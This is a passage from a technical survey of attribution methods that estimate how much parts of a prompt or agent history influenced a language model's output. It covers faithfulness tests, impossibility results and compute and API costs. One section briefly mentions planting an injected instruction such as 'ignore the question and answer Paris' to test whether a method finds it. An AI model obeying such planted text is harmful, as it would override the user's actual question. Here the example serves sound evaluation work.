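A(i) = log p(r | x) − log p(r | x with token i unknown)

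Here x is the prompt and r is the response. The method keeps the token's position in the text and treats only its content as unknown. Because the rest of the prompt stays in place, the intervention is closer to ablation than to prefix gain. The method contributes a principled way to fill the gap, using every token in the vocabulary weighted by how well it fits.

p(r | x with token i unknown) = Σᵥ B(v) · p(r | x with v in position i)

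The weight B(v) is the probability of token v given the prompt on both sides of the gap. A language model predicts only from left to right, so it doesn't supply this number directly. Bayes' rule recovers it from two numbers the model does supply:

B(v) ∝ p(v | text before) · p(text after | text before, v)

Suppose a prompt describes a booking as "insured", and the only other candidate for that word is "confirmed". The model gives "insured" a probability of 0.1 and "confirmed" 0.9, based on the text before the word. It then gives the refund a probability of 0.20 after "insured" and 0.01 after "confirmed". If nothing informative follows the word, the refund's average probability is 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.029, and the score for "insured" is log(0.20 / 0.029) = 1.9.

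Suppose the prompt then discusses the insurer, in words that are 90 times as likely after "insured". The odds of "insured" rise from 1:9 to 10:1, the average rises to 0.183, and the score falls to 0.09. The model's response depends on the word as much as before, but the score falls because the rest of the prompt makes the word easier to predict.

The formula puts a ceiling on this. One term in the average belongs to the actual token, so the average is at least B(actual token) times the original probability, and therefore

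A(i) ≤ −log B(actual token)

A token that the model could fill in with 90% confidence can't score above 0.11, however much the response depends on it. Like leave-one-out, the method assigns low scores to repeated information.

The ceiling also partly explains one of the paper's findings. Shilpika and colleagues computed scores for eight small models on seven short prompts and found that tokens with scores near zero were mostly ones the model could easily guess from the rest of the prompt. This follows in part from the definition of the score, since an easily guessed token can't have a high one. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two older models, had more tokens that were hard to guess and still made no difference to the response. They interpret a high number of such tokens as a sign of incomplete training, which is speculative.

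Scores can also be negative, which means the response would have been more likely with the average replacement. In one prompt, a passage about the Cassini space probe began with the label "Passage" and was followed by a question about the launch date. A Llama model with about a billion parameters responded with a garbled string of quotation marks and repeated answers. The second half of the label had a negative score, and the model favoured an ending that suggested the word "Sentence". When Shilpika and colleagues changed the label to "Sentence", the model gave the year, 1997, in a normal sentence.

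For a broader check, they replaced each prompt token with its most probable alternatives and had the models respond again. Replacing tokens with scores far from zero changed the response more often than replacing tokens with scores near zero. This is better evidence than the log-probabilities alone because it measures changes in what the models wrote.

They also compared the method with five others on six of the models, none larger than about 1.7 billion parameters. Two use gradients: input times gradient, and a variant that averages gradients between a baseline and the input. The other three are occlusion, which masks tokens one at a time; LIME, which fits a simple model to many altered prompts; and ReAgent, which replaces tokens with plausible alternatives. They used four measures of faithfulness to test how well each method's scores predicted the effect of changing the prompt, or of keeping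 only its highest-scoring tokens.

Shilpika and colleagues report that their method did better than the others or came close in most cases. They present the results as charts, without overall averages or a significance test, and seven prompts are too few to rank methods with similar results. Their deletion test also replaced tokens instead of removing them, and replacement resembles the change their own score measures. The comparison supports the modest claim that the method is competitive on short prompts.

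They describe the method as parameter-free because the analyst chooses no baseline, filler or number of samples. Its scores still depend on how the model splits words into tokens. "Passage" was split into two tokens and got lower scores than "Question", which stayed whole, probably in part because each half of a word makes the other easier to predict. The method also needs log-probabilities over the whole vocabulary for both the prompt and the response, and it assumes that the model's probabilities for the prompt are sensible. For an agent history, the prompt would include the customer's words and tool results. Developers often train chat models to predict only the assistant's turns, so a model's probabilities for that text may be poor.

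The method sums over every possible token, which would be impossible for whole messages, but an analyst could sample replacements for a message and weight them by how well they fit the text before and after it. In the refund history, T would still score close to zero, because nearly every replacement that fits a later summary describing the booking as insured would be another tool result with the same information.

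## How faithfulness is tested

There is no known correct value for how much a message influenced a language model, so researchers test attribution scores by changing the input and checking whether the output changes as the scores predict. These tests vary, and a method that ranks first on one can rank last on another.

### Removing units in order of score

A deletion test removes units from the context one at a time, highest-scoring first, until the context is empty. It records the target's log-probability after each removal, which should fall early if the ranking is good. An insertion test starts with an empty context and adds units in the same order, so a good ranking makes the log-probability rise early. Plotting log-probability against the number of units removed or added gives a curve, and the area under it summarizes each test as a single number.

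The refund example is small enough that both tests can be run by hand. The policy P adds 2 to the log-probability. The tool result T and the summary S state the same insurance fact, which adds 5 whether one copy is present or two. The table shows how far the log-probability falls from −2 as messages are removed from the context, and how far it rises from −9 as they are added.

| Ranking | Fall after 1, 2, 3 removals | Total | Rise after 1, 2, 3 additions | Total |
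|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, T, S | 2, 2, 7 | 11 | 2, 7, 7 | 16 |
| T, P, S | 0, 2, 7 | 9 | 5, 7, 7 | 19 |
| T, S, P | 0, 5, 7 | 12 | 5, 5, 7 | 17 |

Larger totals are better. T and S are interchangeable here, so the three rows cover all six possible rankings. The best ranking for insertion (T, P, S) is the worst for deletion. Insertion favors ranking the policy and one proof of insurance first, because together they are enough to make a refund likely, while deletion favors ranking both proofs first, because removing them is the quickest way to make the refund unlikely.

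A test that stops after one removal is misleading on this history. Removing T and S together causes a drop of 5, more than removing any other pair, so the insurance fact matters. But removing T alone changes nothing, so the test gives a score of 0 to a method that ranks T first and 2 to a method that ranks P first.

Other tests use a fixed group of top-ranked units. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, credits DeYoung and colleagues with codifying two of them, which extend the drop and hold scores from one unit to a group. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction when the top units are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only the top units remain. A good ranking therefore has a high comprehensiveness score and a low sufficiency score. If the top two messages are T and S, comprehensiveness is 5 and sufficiency is 2. If the top two are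 T and P, the scores are 2 and 0.

The test that Cohen-Wang and colleagues use for context attribution is comprehensiveness on a logarithmic scale:

top-k drop = log p(y | C) − log p(y | C without the k highest-scoring units)

On this scale, a fall from 0.001 to 0.0001 counts as much as a fall from 0.9 to 0.09.

None of these tests checks the size of the scores. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) criticizes comprehensiveness and sufficiency for treating all the selected tokens equally, even when the method rated one far above another. A method that scores T and P at 5 and 4.9 does exactly as well as one that scores them at 5 and 0.1, as long as S ranks below both tokens.

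### Predicting random removals

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also treat the scores as predictions. They repeatedly remove a random set of units and add up the scores of those that remain. They then compute the correlation between these sums and the output's probability after each removal. This tests the relative sizes of the scores, including those of units that never reach the top of the list.

For the refund example, the next table gives the ordinary Pearson correlation over all eight combinations of messages.

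| Method | Scores for P, T, S | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 2, 0, 0 | 0.42 |
| Prefix gain | 2, 5, 0 | 0.64 |
| Gain from each message alone | 2, 5, 5 | 0.83 |
| Shapley or linear fit | 2, 2.5, 2.5 | 0.85 |

No set of scores can achieve a correlation above 0.85, because adding scores can't represent the overlap between two copies of one fact. A correlation below 1 may reflect this overlap in the context rather than an attribution error. The linear fit ranks first because it minimizes the same prediction error that the test measures. Prefix gain does badly even though it identifies the message where the insurance fact entered the history.

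### Planted causes and annotators

A researcher can also plant a cause, such as an instruction to give a certain wrong answer, and check whether the method ranks it first. This test comes closest to having a known answer, but it is valid only if the planted text actually caused the output. In one of ContextCite's apparent misses, the model refused to summarize an article even when the planted instruction was removed. Running the model without the planted text catches such cases.

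Planted texts also have large, obvious effects, so a method that finds "ignore the question and answer Paris" may still miss a policy clause that makes a cancellation slightly more likely.

The remaining test compares the scores with labels from people or from another language model. The labels mark the parts of the input a reader would expect to matter, so agreement with them measures plausibility. Agreement is evidence of faithfulness only if someone has shown that the labelled text influenced the output, for example by removing it and running the model again.

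Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compared integrated gradients, attention rollout and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, on a small sentiment classifier. Faithfulness was one of its criteria, but the study judged it by inspecting which words each method highlighted. Integrated gradients did well because it highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging", while rollout did badly because it favoured punctuation and a special token. The highlighted words may well be the ones the model relied on, but the study did not test this by removing them. Rollout's highlights could also be the faithful ones, since a punctuation mark can hold a summary of its sentence.

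### Grading ablation by ablation

Most of these tests remove text and measure the effect, which is also how ablation methods compute their scores. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) warned that flaws in the usual tests lead to inaccurate and unfair comparisons. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) cites them for the more specific complaint that when a test closely resembles a method, it mostly measures that resemblance, with the test itself taken as the ground truth.

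*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) compares several methods with value zeroing, which zeroes a token's representation inside the network and measures the effect. Huang and Chan point out that value zeroing should in theory be impossible to beat on a deletion test that measures changes in probability. They therefore counted how often the predicted label flipped, which weakens value zeroing's advantage but doesn't remove it.

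Gradient-based methods can have a similar advantage when testers check whether the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that methods designed to satisfy this condition pass trivially.

The circularity is arguably harmless if influence is defined as the effect of removing text. Ablation then measures influence directly, and methods that need less compute can be judged by how well they approximate it. This definition suits an auditor who wants to know what the model would have done without a passage. But deleting a tool result, replacing it with filler and reversing what it says have different effects, so a test based on deletion can't settle which method best predicts the effect of a reversal.

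A method that removes text, as the test does, can still fail it. Leave-one-out measures the exact effect of removing each part alone, but it misses the joint effect of T and S and did badly in the TracLLM experiments. ContextCite's scores come from one set of random removals and must predict the effects of new ones, as in an ordinary test on fresh data.

The most convincing test of faithfulness uses a different kind of change from the one that produced the scores. A deletion-based ranking deserves more trust if it also predicts the effects of replacing text, or finds planted causes, than if it only predicts the effects of deletions.

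Researchers also have freedom in choosing a test's settings. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) identifies at least three settings that a tester must choose in a typical faithfulness test, including how much of the input to change at each step and what to replace it with. It shows how someone could exploit these choices to favour a method. A comparison that reports only one combination of settings is therefore weaker evidence than one that reports several.

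*Explainable AI needs formalization* criticizes faithfulness tests and most attribution methods for giving credit to "suppressor variables", inputs that have no statistical relation to the answer but help a model cancel out noise. Suppose a thermometer reads three degrees too high and a separate note records this error. The note by itself gives no information about the temperature, but a model that uses it to correct the reading will answer differently without it. If the scores are supposed to measure influence, the note should get credit. The criticism applies only if someone reads the scores as showing which inputs carry information about the temperature.

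### When deletion damages the input

Deleting part of a text damages what remains, which distorts deletion-based faithfulness tests as well as ablation scores. A ranking would probably do very well in a deletion test if its top item were the marker that precedes the assistant's reply, because removing that marker disrupts almost any output. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) calls reliance on unnatural inputs the main drawback of common faithfulness tests.

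Measuring the damage requires a case where the right answer is known. *AttributionLab* (2023) designs image classifiers and data so that its developers know which pixels matter. They ranked attribution methods by agreement with these pixels, then ranked them again with the usual tests. The two rankings differed significantly when altered images triggered behaviour that the original images did not. Altering even an unimportant pixel can then change a classifier's output. The developers conclude that the usual tests are unreliable in this setting.

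Tests on ordinary image classifiers have related problems. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that existing tests were often poor at distinguishing established methods from random attribution maps. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) reports ablation tests on medical images but does not treat them as a measure of faithfulness, because its experiment couldn't separate the possible causes of a drop in confidence.

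Language models may be less affected by missing words than image classifiers are by missing pixels, so these results don't directly apply to text. A random ranking is still a useful control. If removing the same amount of text at random lowers the log-probability just as much, the test gives no evidence that the method's ranking is better than random.

### Keeping equal amounts of the input

One attempt to reduce the damage replaces fixed deletions with random ones. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* introduced two such measures in 2023, Soft-NS for sufficiency and Soft-NC for comprehensiveness, and Zhao and Shan adapted them to text-generating models in 2024. Both measures treat each token's attribution score as a probability. In Soft-NS, a token with a score of 0.8 keeps its embedding in 80% of runs and gets a vector of zeros in the rest. Soft-NC reverses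 the probabilities, so high-scoring tokens are usually replaced with zeros.

Both measures compare the model's predictions for the next token before and after the change:

Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D_keep) / D₀

Soft-NC = D_remove / D₀

D is the Hellinger distance, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. D₀ is the distance when every input embedding is zero. D_keep is the distance when the tester tends to keep the high-scoring tokens, and D_remove is the distance when the tester tends to remove them. The distance covers the whole vocabulary, so it also changes when probability shifts among tokens unrelated to the target.

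Huang and Chan found that a method can do better on these measures by giving higher scores overall. Suppose one method scores four tokens at 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and another gives them the squares of those scores (0.81, 0.25, 0.16 and 0.04). Both methods rank the tokens identically, but the sufficiency test keeps an average of 2 tokens for the first and 1.26 for the second.

The effect on real comparisons was large. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random scores kept an average of 80 words and reached a sufficiency of 0.132. DeepLIFT, which sends differences from a baseline back through the network, kept 20 words and reached 0.087. Only Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, beat random scores, keeping 62 words and reaching 0.138.

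Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen separately for each method so that the average probability of keeping a token equals a fixed value π:

(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

Here m is the number of tokens. In the example with four tokens, a power of 0.5 turns the second method's scores into the first's, and the two get the same result. Huang and Chan repeat the test for 19 values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random draws at each, and report the area under the curve. With this correction, random scores fell from second place to last in sufficiency on the same film reviews.

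They then compared eight methods and a random control on five datasets, using Llama and Mistral-7B. The table lists the highest score in each case. Grad-ELLM combines gradients with a measure of how strongly the model attends to each token.

| Dataset | Sufficiency, Llama | Sufficiency, Mistral | Comprehensiveness, Llama | Comprehensiveness, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | Attention, 0.603 | Value zeroing, 0.526 | Grad-ELLM, 0.437 | DeepLIFT, 0.497 |
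| Single sentences (SST2) | Value zeroing, 0.594 | Value zeroing, 0.474 | Grad-ELLM, 0.315 | Random, 0.466 |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | Saliency, 0.384 | ReAGent, 0.407 | Grad-ELLM, 2.398 | Saliency, 0.498 |
| Questions on stories (TellMeWhy) | Integrated gradients, 0.526 | Value zeroing, 0.491 | DeepLIFT, 0.756 | Attention and value zeroing, 0.632 |
| Biographies (WikiBio) | DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, 0.476 | Saliency, 0.573 | Value zeroing, 0.812 | Value zeroing, 0.765 |

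The best-scoring method changes with the dataset, the model and the measure, often by small margins. On sufficiency, every method had a higher average than random scores on both models. Comprehensiveness hardly separates the methods from chance. On Llama, random scores had a higher average than attention, value zeroing and ReAGent, and on single sentences with Mistral they scored higher than every method. Huang and Chan report that the methods had an advantage over random scores only when π was above about 0.5. They can't tell whether this is because the methods rank the top words badly or because the models need more surrounding text to do the task.

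Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but this is only weak evidence that it is the best method. Its lead on Llama came entirely from BoolQ, where scores were several times larger than on the other datasets. Over the other four datasets, value zeroing averaged 0.568, attention 0.567 and Grad-ELLM 0.550. On Mistral, Grad-ELLM led DeepLIFT by only 0.520 to 0.517. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers Grad-ELLM combines for each dataset and model, using the same kind of scores reported in the comparison.

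Huang and Chan's conventional insertion test gave a different ranking of the methods. On both models, Grad-ELLM did worse than every method except ReAGent and the random control. They explain that its scores are spread over many tokens, so a little noise can change the order of the top few. Grad-ELLM is therefore a poor choice for an auditor who will read only the first three entries.

The correction fixes an unfairness, and any comparison that uses scores as probabilities should include it. But as Huang and Chan acknowledge, the inputs are still unnatural, because a sentence with some words replaced by zeros is unlike anything the model saw in training.

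### When the evidence is spread out

Jantsch and colleagues used their zero-vector test to compare ten rankings on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, including one from their own method, Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP), and a random control. The total score is recovery minus disruption. Recovery is the probability left with only the top-ranked tokens, and disruption is the probability left without them.

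In questions about a passage, the answer usually sits in one short span. In film reviews, many words reveal the reviewer's opinion.

| Method | Total, passages | Total, reviews | Disruption, reviews | Recovery, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.75 | 1.49 | 84.44 | 85.93 |
| Last-layer attention | 60.08 | 11.89 | 79.68 | 91.57 |
| Average attention | 72.40 | 11.53 | 79.89 | 91.42 |
| Integrated gradients | 61.61 | 11.12 | 81.29 | 92.41 |
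| DePass | 59.16 | −15.84 | 85.49 | 69.65 |
| LTP | 74.78 | 30.17 | 69.34 | 99.51 |

Jantsch and colleagues write that every competing method "degrades sharply" on the reviews while LTP keeps a large lead. DePass, which splits the network's internal states into contributions from each token, did worse than random. LTP has by far the best total, but its score also fell by more than half.

Part of the fall probably comes from the test. When many words express the same opinion, plenty remain after a few are removed, just as S remains after T is removed. The model also has only two likely answers to choose from, so it can give the right one a high probability on little evidence. Random deletion gave a disruption of 84.44 on the reviews and 50.64 on the passages, so even a perfect ranking would have had less room to stand out on the reviews.

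The result also depends on the model. The team tested only one other model on the film reviews, the older Llama-2-7B-Chat, and with it average attention outscored LTP by 31.85 to 26.32. With that model, average attention also scored slightly higher on the reviews than on the passages, so attention scores do not always perform much worse when evidence is spread out.

LTP's developers ran this comparison themselves, as Huang and Chan did with Grad-ELLM. The reviews they used were 200 to 500 characters long, much shorter than a typical agent history. They recognized that zero vectors may produce unnatural inputs and checked LTP against another kind of intervention, but only for attention heads inside the model, not for input tokens.

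### A limit on complete and linear methods

Some attribution methods cannot answer certain questions, however well they are tested. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves this for methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the change in output from the baseline x′ to the input x. SHAP replaces f(x′) with an average over baseline inputs. Linearity means, roughly, that if a model is a sum of separate parts, its scores are the sums of the parts' individual scores.

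The theorem concerns how the model behaves near the input, for example whether a small increase in one feature would change the output. It assumes that features vary continuously, that the baseline extends beyond the neighbourhood of the input, and that the set of possible models is rich enough, which moderately large neural networks easily satisfy.

A model with a single feature shows why the scores can fail. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 1, and consider three functions:

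- f(x) = x rises steadily from 0 to 1.
- g rises to 1 at x = 0.5 and then stays flat.
- h rises to 1.5 at x = 0.75 and then falls back to 1.

Each function is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness gives the feature a score of 1 in all three cases. A small increase from x = 1 would raise f, leave g unchanged and, if the slopes continue, lower h. Nobody can tell from the score which of these would happen. In a model that adds up separate functions of many features, linearity means the same problem arises for each feature.

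Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of hypothesis tests. Someone looks at the scores and decides whether the model has a certain property near the input, such as responding to a given feature. Sensitivity is the chance of saying yes when the property is present, and specificity is the chance of saying no when it is absent, each measured on the least favourable model. For any decision rule based on complete and linear scores,

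sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss already achieves 1. The result is a worst-case guarantee, so the scores may still be informative about a particular trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues add an average-case result, and their experiments with neural networks on real data show that the problem also occurs outside contrived functions.

Complete scores can still be accurate under the theorem. The score of 1 describes how far the output moved between the baseline and the input, and it fails only when used to answer a different question. The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients or leave-one-out, because neither is complete. Plain gradients describe the local slope, as long as the change is small enough for the slope to stay about the same.

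The theorem's assumptions don't cover whole messages, which are either present or absent, but Shapley values have a similar weakness there, because you can't tell from a message's Shapley value alone what deleting it would do. T has a Shapley value of 2.5 in the refund history, where deleting it changes nothing. It would also have a value of 2.5 in a history where it had no copy and always added 2.5, and deleting it there would cause a drop of 2.5.

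Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a concrete question and querying the model repeatedly to answer it. They prove that this brute-force approach can outperform SHAP and integrated gradients. An auditor who wants to know whether the refund depended on the insurance fact can remove every message that states the fact and run the model again, though the auditor must find them all first.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a separate impossibility result for much simpler functions, showing that no individual scores can be faithful when even one group of features is correlated. It proposes scoring groups of features instead, so T and S in the refund history would share one score of 5.

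## What each method costs

The most direct way to learn what a model would have done without a message is to run it without that message. This takes a lot of compute in a long agent history, because there may be hundreds of messages to remove and each run has to read nearly all the others. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) uses the common approximation that a forward pass takes 2PT arithmetic operations for a model with P parameters reading T tokens. So for a given model, we can compare methods by counting the tokens it processes.

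### A history of 200 messages

Suppose a history has 200 messages of 500 tokens each, 100,000 tokens in total, and the target is a tool call of 200 tokens. Leave-one-out runs the model 200 times on about 99,700 tokens per run, or about 20 million tokens altogether.

Much of this work repeats earlier computation. At every layer, a model computes two vectors for each token: a key, which helps determine the token's attention weights, and a value, which holds the content attention passes on. Both depend only on the token and the text before it, so software can cache and reuse them for any context that begins the same way. When message 150 is deleted, the first 149 messages need no new computation. Averaged over all deletions, caching halves the number of tokens the model must process.

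Prefix gain benefits far more because the model processes the history only once. After each message, the software scores the target, discards the target's keys and values, and continues. The history takes 100,000 tokens, and scoring a 200-token target after each of 200 messages takes another 40,000.

In the table, N is the number of tokens in the history, n is the number of messages, and m is the number of tokens in the target.

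| Method | Tokens, approximately | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | N + m | 100,000 |
| Prefix gain, with caching | N + nm | 140,000 |
| Each message alone | N + nm | 140,000 |
| One gradient | 3(N + m) | 300,000 |
| 64 random halves | 64(N/2 + m) | 3.2 million |
| Leave-one-out, with caching | nN/2 | 10 million |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 150(N + m) | 15 million |
| Leave-one-out | nN | 20 million |
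| Shapley values, 20 random orders | 10nN | 200 million |

In the gradient rows, a forward and a backward pass together count as three forward passes. For a model with 70 billion parameters on hardware that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second, leave-one-out without caching would take nearly eight hours, one gradient would take seven minutes, and prefix gain would take just over three minutes.

The methods also scale differently. If the history doubles in length and the messages stay the same size, leave-one-out needs four times as much compute, while a gradient or prefix gain needs twice as much. Splitting the same history into 5,000 sentences widens the gap, raising leave-one-out to 500 million tokens and prefix gain to 1.1 million but leaving the gradient at 300,000. The compute needed for random halves depends on how many the analyst draws, and ContextCite needs more of them when more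 units matter.

The biggest simplification here is treating every token as needing the same amount of computation. Attention compares each token with all the tokens before it, so its total work grows with the square of the context length. In a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, attention makes up half the work on a token at around position 30,000 and three-quarters at position 100,000. Accounting for this growth would favour random halves, because a context half as long needs only a quarter of the attention work. It would also reduce the estimated benefit of caching for leave-one-out, because caching avoids only a third of the attention work. The tokens the model still has to process come late in the context and have the most text before them.

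### Why the cache ends at the deletion

To compute a leave-one-out score, the model has to process everything after the deleted message again. Deleting only that message's keys and values from the cache leaves information from it in the entries for later messages, because the model computed those entries while attending to it. A mask that applies only to the target has the same problem.

Keeping the later entries would require processing just 40,000 tokens for all 200 deletions, but it would measure only each message's direct effect on the target's tokens.

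The cache can be reused only up to the first removed message, so testing late messages takes far fewer tokens than testing early ones. Once the full history in the example is cached, scoring the last 20 messages takes about 100,000 tokens, while scoring the first 20 takes 1.9 million. Caching barely helps when a random half of the messages is removed, because the first removed message is usually among the first few in the history.

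### Backward passes and memory

The backward pass does up to twice the work of the forward pass. For attention, *LazyFlash* (2026) counts two large matrix products in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. The linear layers also need two products in the backward pass for each one in the forward pass, but one of the two computes the gradient of the weights, which attribution doesn't use. If the software skips that product, the forward and backward passes together take between two and three times the work of a forward pass alone, and closer to three when attention accounts for most of the work.

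Memory is usually the tighter limit, and saliency ran out of it on the long histories that Qian and colleagues tested. During a forward pass, software can discard a layer's intermediate results once the next layer has its input, keeping only the keys and values. The backward pass needs the intermediate results, because the chain rule uses each layer's slope at the values it computed. The software must therefore store them for every token and layer until the backward pass uses them.

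Suppose the 8-billion-parameter model stores ten vectors of 4,096 numbers per token in each of its 32 layers, at two bytes per number. That takes roughly 2.6 megabytes per token, or 260 gigabytes for the whole history. The GPUs in the AttriBoT experiments had 80 gigabytes each. The cached keys and values for the same history would take only about 13 gigabytes in Llama-3.1-8B, which uses smaller vectors for them.

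Checkpointing saves memory by repeating some computation. The software stores only the vectors that enter each layer and recomputes the other intermediate results one layer at a time during the backward pass. In the example, the stored vectors take 26 gigabytes, the layer being processed takes about 8, and the weights take 16, so the job would fit on one 80-gigabyte GPU. The recomputation adds roughly one forward pass, so a gradient takes about 400,000 token equivalents instead of 300,000.

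Integrated gradients needs no more memory than a single gradient if the steps run one at a time, but running several at once multiplies memory use. Even on film reviews, Huang and Chan used 16 steps in batches of eight, partly to save memory on a 48-gigabyte GPU.

Attention scores have a different memory problem. For 100,000 tokens, one head's full matrix of attention weights has ten billion entries and takes 20 gigabytes, and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads. Fast attention software never stores these matrices, so an analyst has to compute the rows for the target's 200 tokens separately.

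### Measured times on short texts

Huang and Chan timed each method on the film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The target was a single word, "Positive" or "Negative". The reviews probably averaged about 160 words, since 80 words were kept when the scores were random.

| Method | Seconds per review |
|---|---|
| Attention | 0.31 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.32 |
| Saliency | 0.63 |
| Input times gradient | 0.63 |
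| DeepLIFT | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients, 16 steps | 6.45 |
| ReAGent | 17.50 |
| Value zeroing | 45.20 |

Saliency took twice as long as attention, as expected for a short text if the software skips the weight gradients. Integrated gradients took only ten times as long as saliency despite its 16 steps, probably because batches use the GPU more efficiently. At the same rate, 50 steps would take about 20 seconds. ReAGent would have taken longer if Huang and Chan had not limited its search to keep the running time manageable.

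These times can't be scaled up in proportion to the length of an agent history. On the reviews, value zeroing took about 146 times as long as attention. But it tests each token separately, so at one pass per token it would process about ten billion tokens in the example, 100,000 times as many as one forward pass.

### Making leave-one-out cheaper

AttriBoT is a set of combinable methods for approximating leave-one-out scores. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel tested them on questions about Wikipedia articles and scientific papers, mainly with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Caching could in theory make leave-one-out twice as fast. In practice it made it 1.6 times as fast and hardly changed the scores.

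Coarse-to-fine scoring removes whole paragraphs first, keeps the few with the largest effects, then removes single sentences from a context containing only those paragraphs. For the 5,000 sentences in the example, an analyst could score the 200 messages, keep four, and score their 100 sentences. This takes about 20 million tokens instead of 500 million. The method assumes that removing a paragraph has about the same effect as removing its sentences one at a time and adding up the effects. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles, the paragraph effects and the summed sentence effects had a correlation of 0.97.

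The assumption is less safe for agent histories. Removing T or S alone from the refund history has no effect, so the first round could discard both. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel recommend removing duplicates from the context before scoring it. This is easy when a search has returned the same passage twice, but harder when the second copy is a summary that also contains other information. The second round also leaves out most of the history, so it scores the sentences in a context very different from the one the agent acted in.

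The third method scores the large model's response with a smaller proxy model. On HotpotQA, scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model and took about a ninth of the computation. The correlation was 0.88 with a 1-billion-parameter model. Proxies from a different model family, such as Mistral 7B for Llama, did somewhat worse.

A proxy can also produce a shortlist for the large model to rescore. The ten sentences that the 8-billion-parameter model ranked highest, out of about 41 per question, included 85% of those with unusually high scores under the large model. Rescoring can correct the order of the shortlist, but it can't recover the 15% that were left off.

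Together, these methods made scoring more than 300 times as fast. Scoring then took about a thirtieth as long as writing the answer with the large model, which averaged 18 to 52 GPU-seconds depending on the dataset. On HotpotQA, a 300-fold speedup reduced agreement with sentences that people had marked as important by only 10%. That small drop makes the method look more faithful to the large model than it is, because its scores stayed closer to the human labels than to the large model's own leave-one-out scores.

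For a given amount of GPU time, AttriBoT generally approximated leave-one-out better than ContextCite, gradients, attention weights or text similarity did. Attention weights were an exception with Qwen 72B, where they did unexpectedly well. The comparison favors AttriBoT because it treats leave-one-out, which AttriBoT is designed to approximate, as the correct answer. The contexts were also short, averaging 1,249 to 4,116 tokens, so the results may not hold for agent histories of 100,000 tokens.

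Liaw and colleagues' sketching method needs no more evaluations for a long context than for a short one. They also proved that no method that queries the model's values and derivatives in the same way can reduce this number by more than a constant factor in the worst case. But they tested the method on only 12 paragraphs, and acknowledge that exact leave-one-out may be faster at that size. Each evaluation includes a backward pass, so long histories would run into the same memory limits as with gradient methods.

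### What access each method needs

Computing power doesn't help if the model's owner doesn't provide the necessary quantities.

| Access | Methods it allows |
|---|---|
| Weights and internal values | Gradients, relevance propagation, attention scores, value zeroing, sketching |
| Log-probabilities of a supplied output | Leave-one-out, ContextCite, Shapley values, prefix gain, each message alone |
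| Sampled text | Rerunning the model and comparing what it writes |

The method in the middle row requires more than many interfaces offer. According to *OpenAI-Compatible API with Logprobs*, documentation from the chip maker FuriosaAI, OpenAI's standard returns log-probabilities for tokens the model generates, while an extension in vLLM, a program for running open models, also returns them for tokens in the prompt. To score a recorded tool call, an analyst needs to place the call at the end of the prompt and get log-probabilities for its tokens. Log-probabilities of newly generated text don't help if the model writes something other than the recorded call when a message is missing.

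Even the first service has become less common. The evidence for OpenAI's models comes mostly from users of its developer forum and runs only to early 2026, so it may not apply to the newest models. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user lists an error message for the GPT-5 series saying that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities. In January 2026, the user who started the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* got log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off, but received an empty list when the output had to follow a fixed format. This could seriously restrict the method's use on agents, whose tool calls also follow fixed formats.

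A user in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* reports that the older model GPT-4.1 nano returned the 20 most likely tokens at each position. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* set the model's shutdown date as October 23, 2026. An undated post in *Get logprobs at output token level* reports that Google's interface rejected a request for log probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

An analyst who has only sampled text can remove a message, run the model many times and count how often it takes the recorded action. In the refund example, removing the policy lowers the probability of the call from 13.5% to 1.8%. In 100 runs of each version, the call would appear about 14 times with the policy and 2 times without it, a clear difference. But adding the policy when the other two messages are absent raises the probability from 0.01% to 0.09%. Detecting that change by sampling would take around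 10,000 runs of each version, whereas log-probabilities require one run of each.

For the history of 200 messages, 100 runs of each version would generate about 20,000 actions. If the provider reprocessed the history for every run, the model would have to process two billion tokens. Another approach needs fewer runs: use an open proxy model to pick the ten messages that seem most influential, then sample from the original model with the full history and with each of the ten removed in turn. This takes 1,100 runs and tests the shortlist on the model that acted, but it can't find a message the proxy missed.

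## How scores depend on the rest of the context

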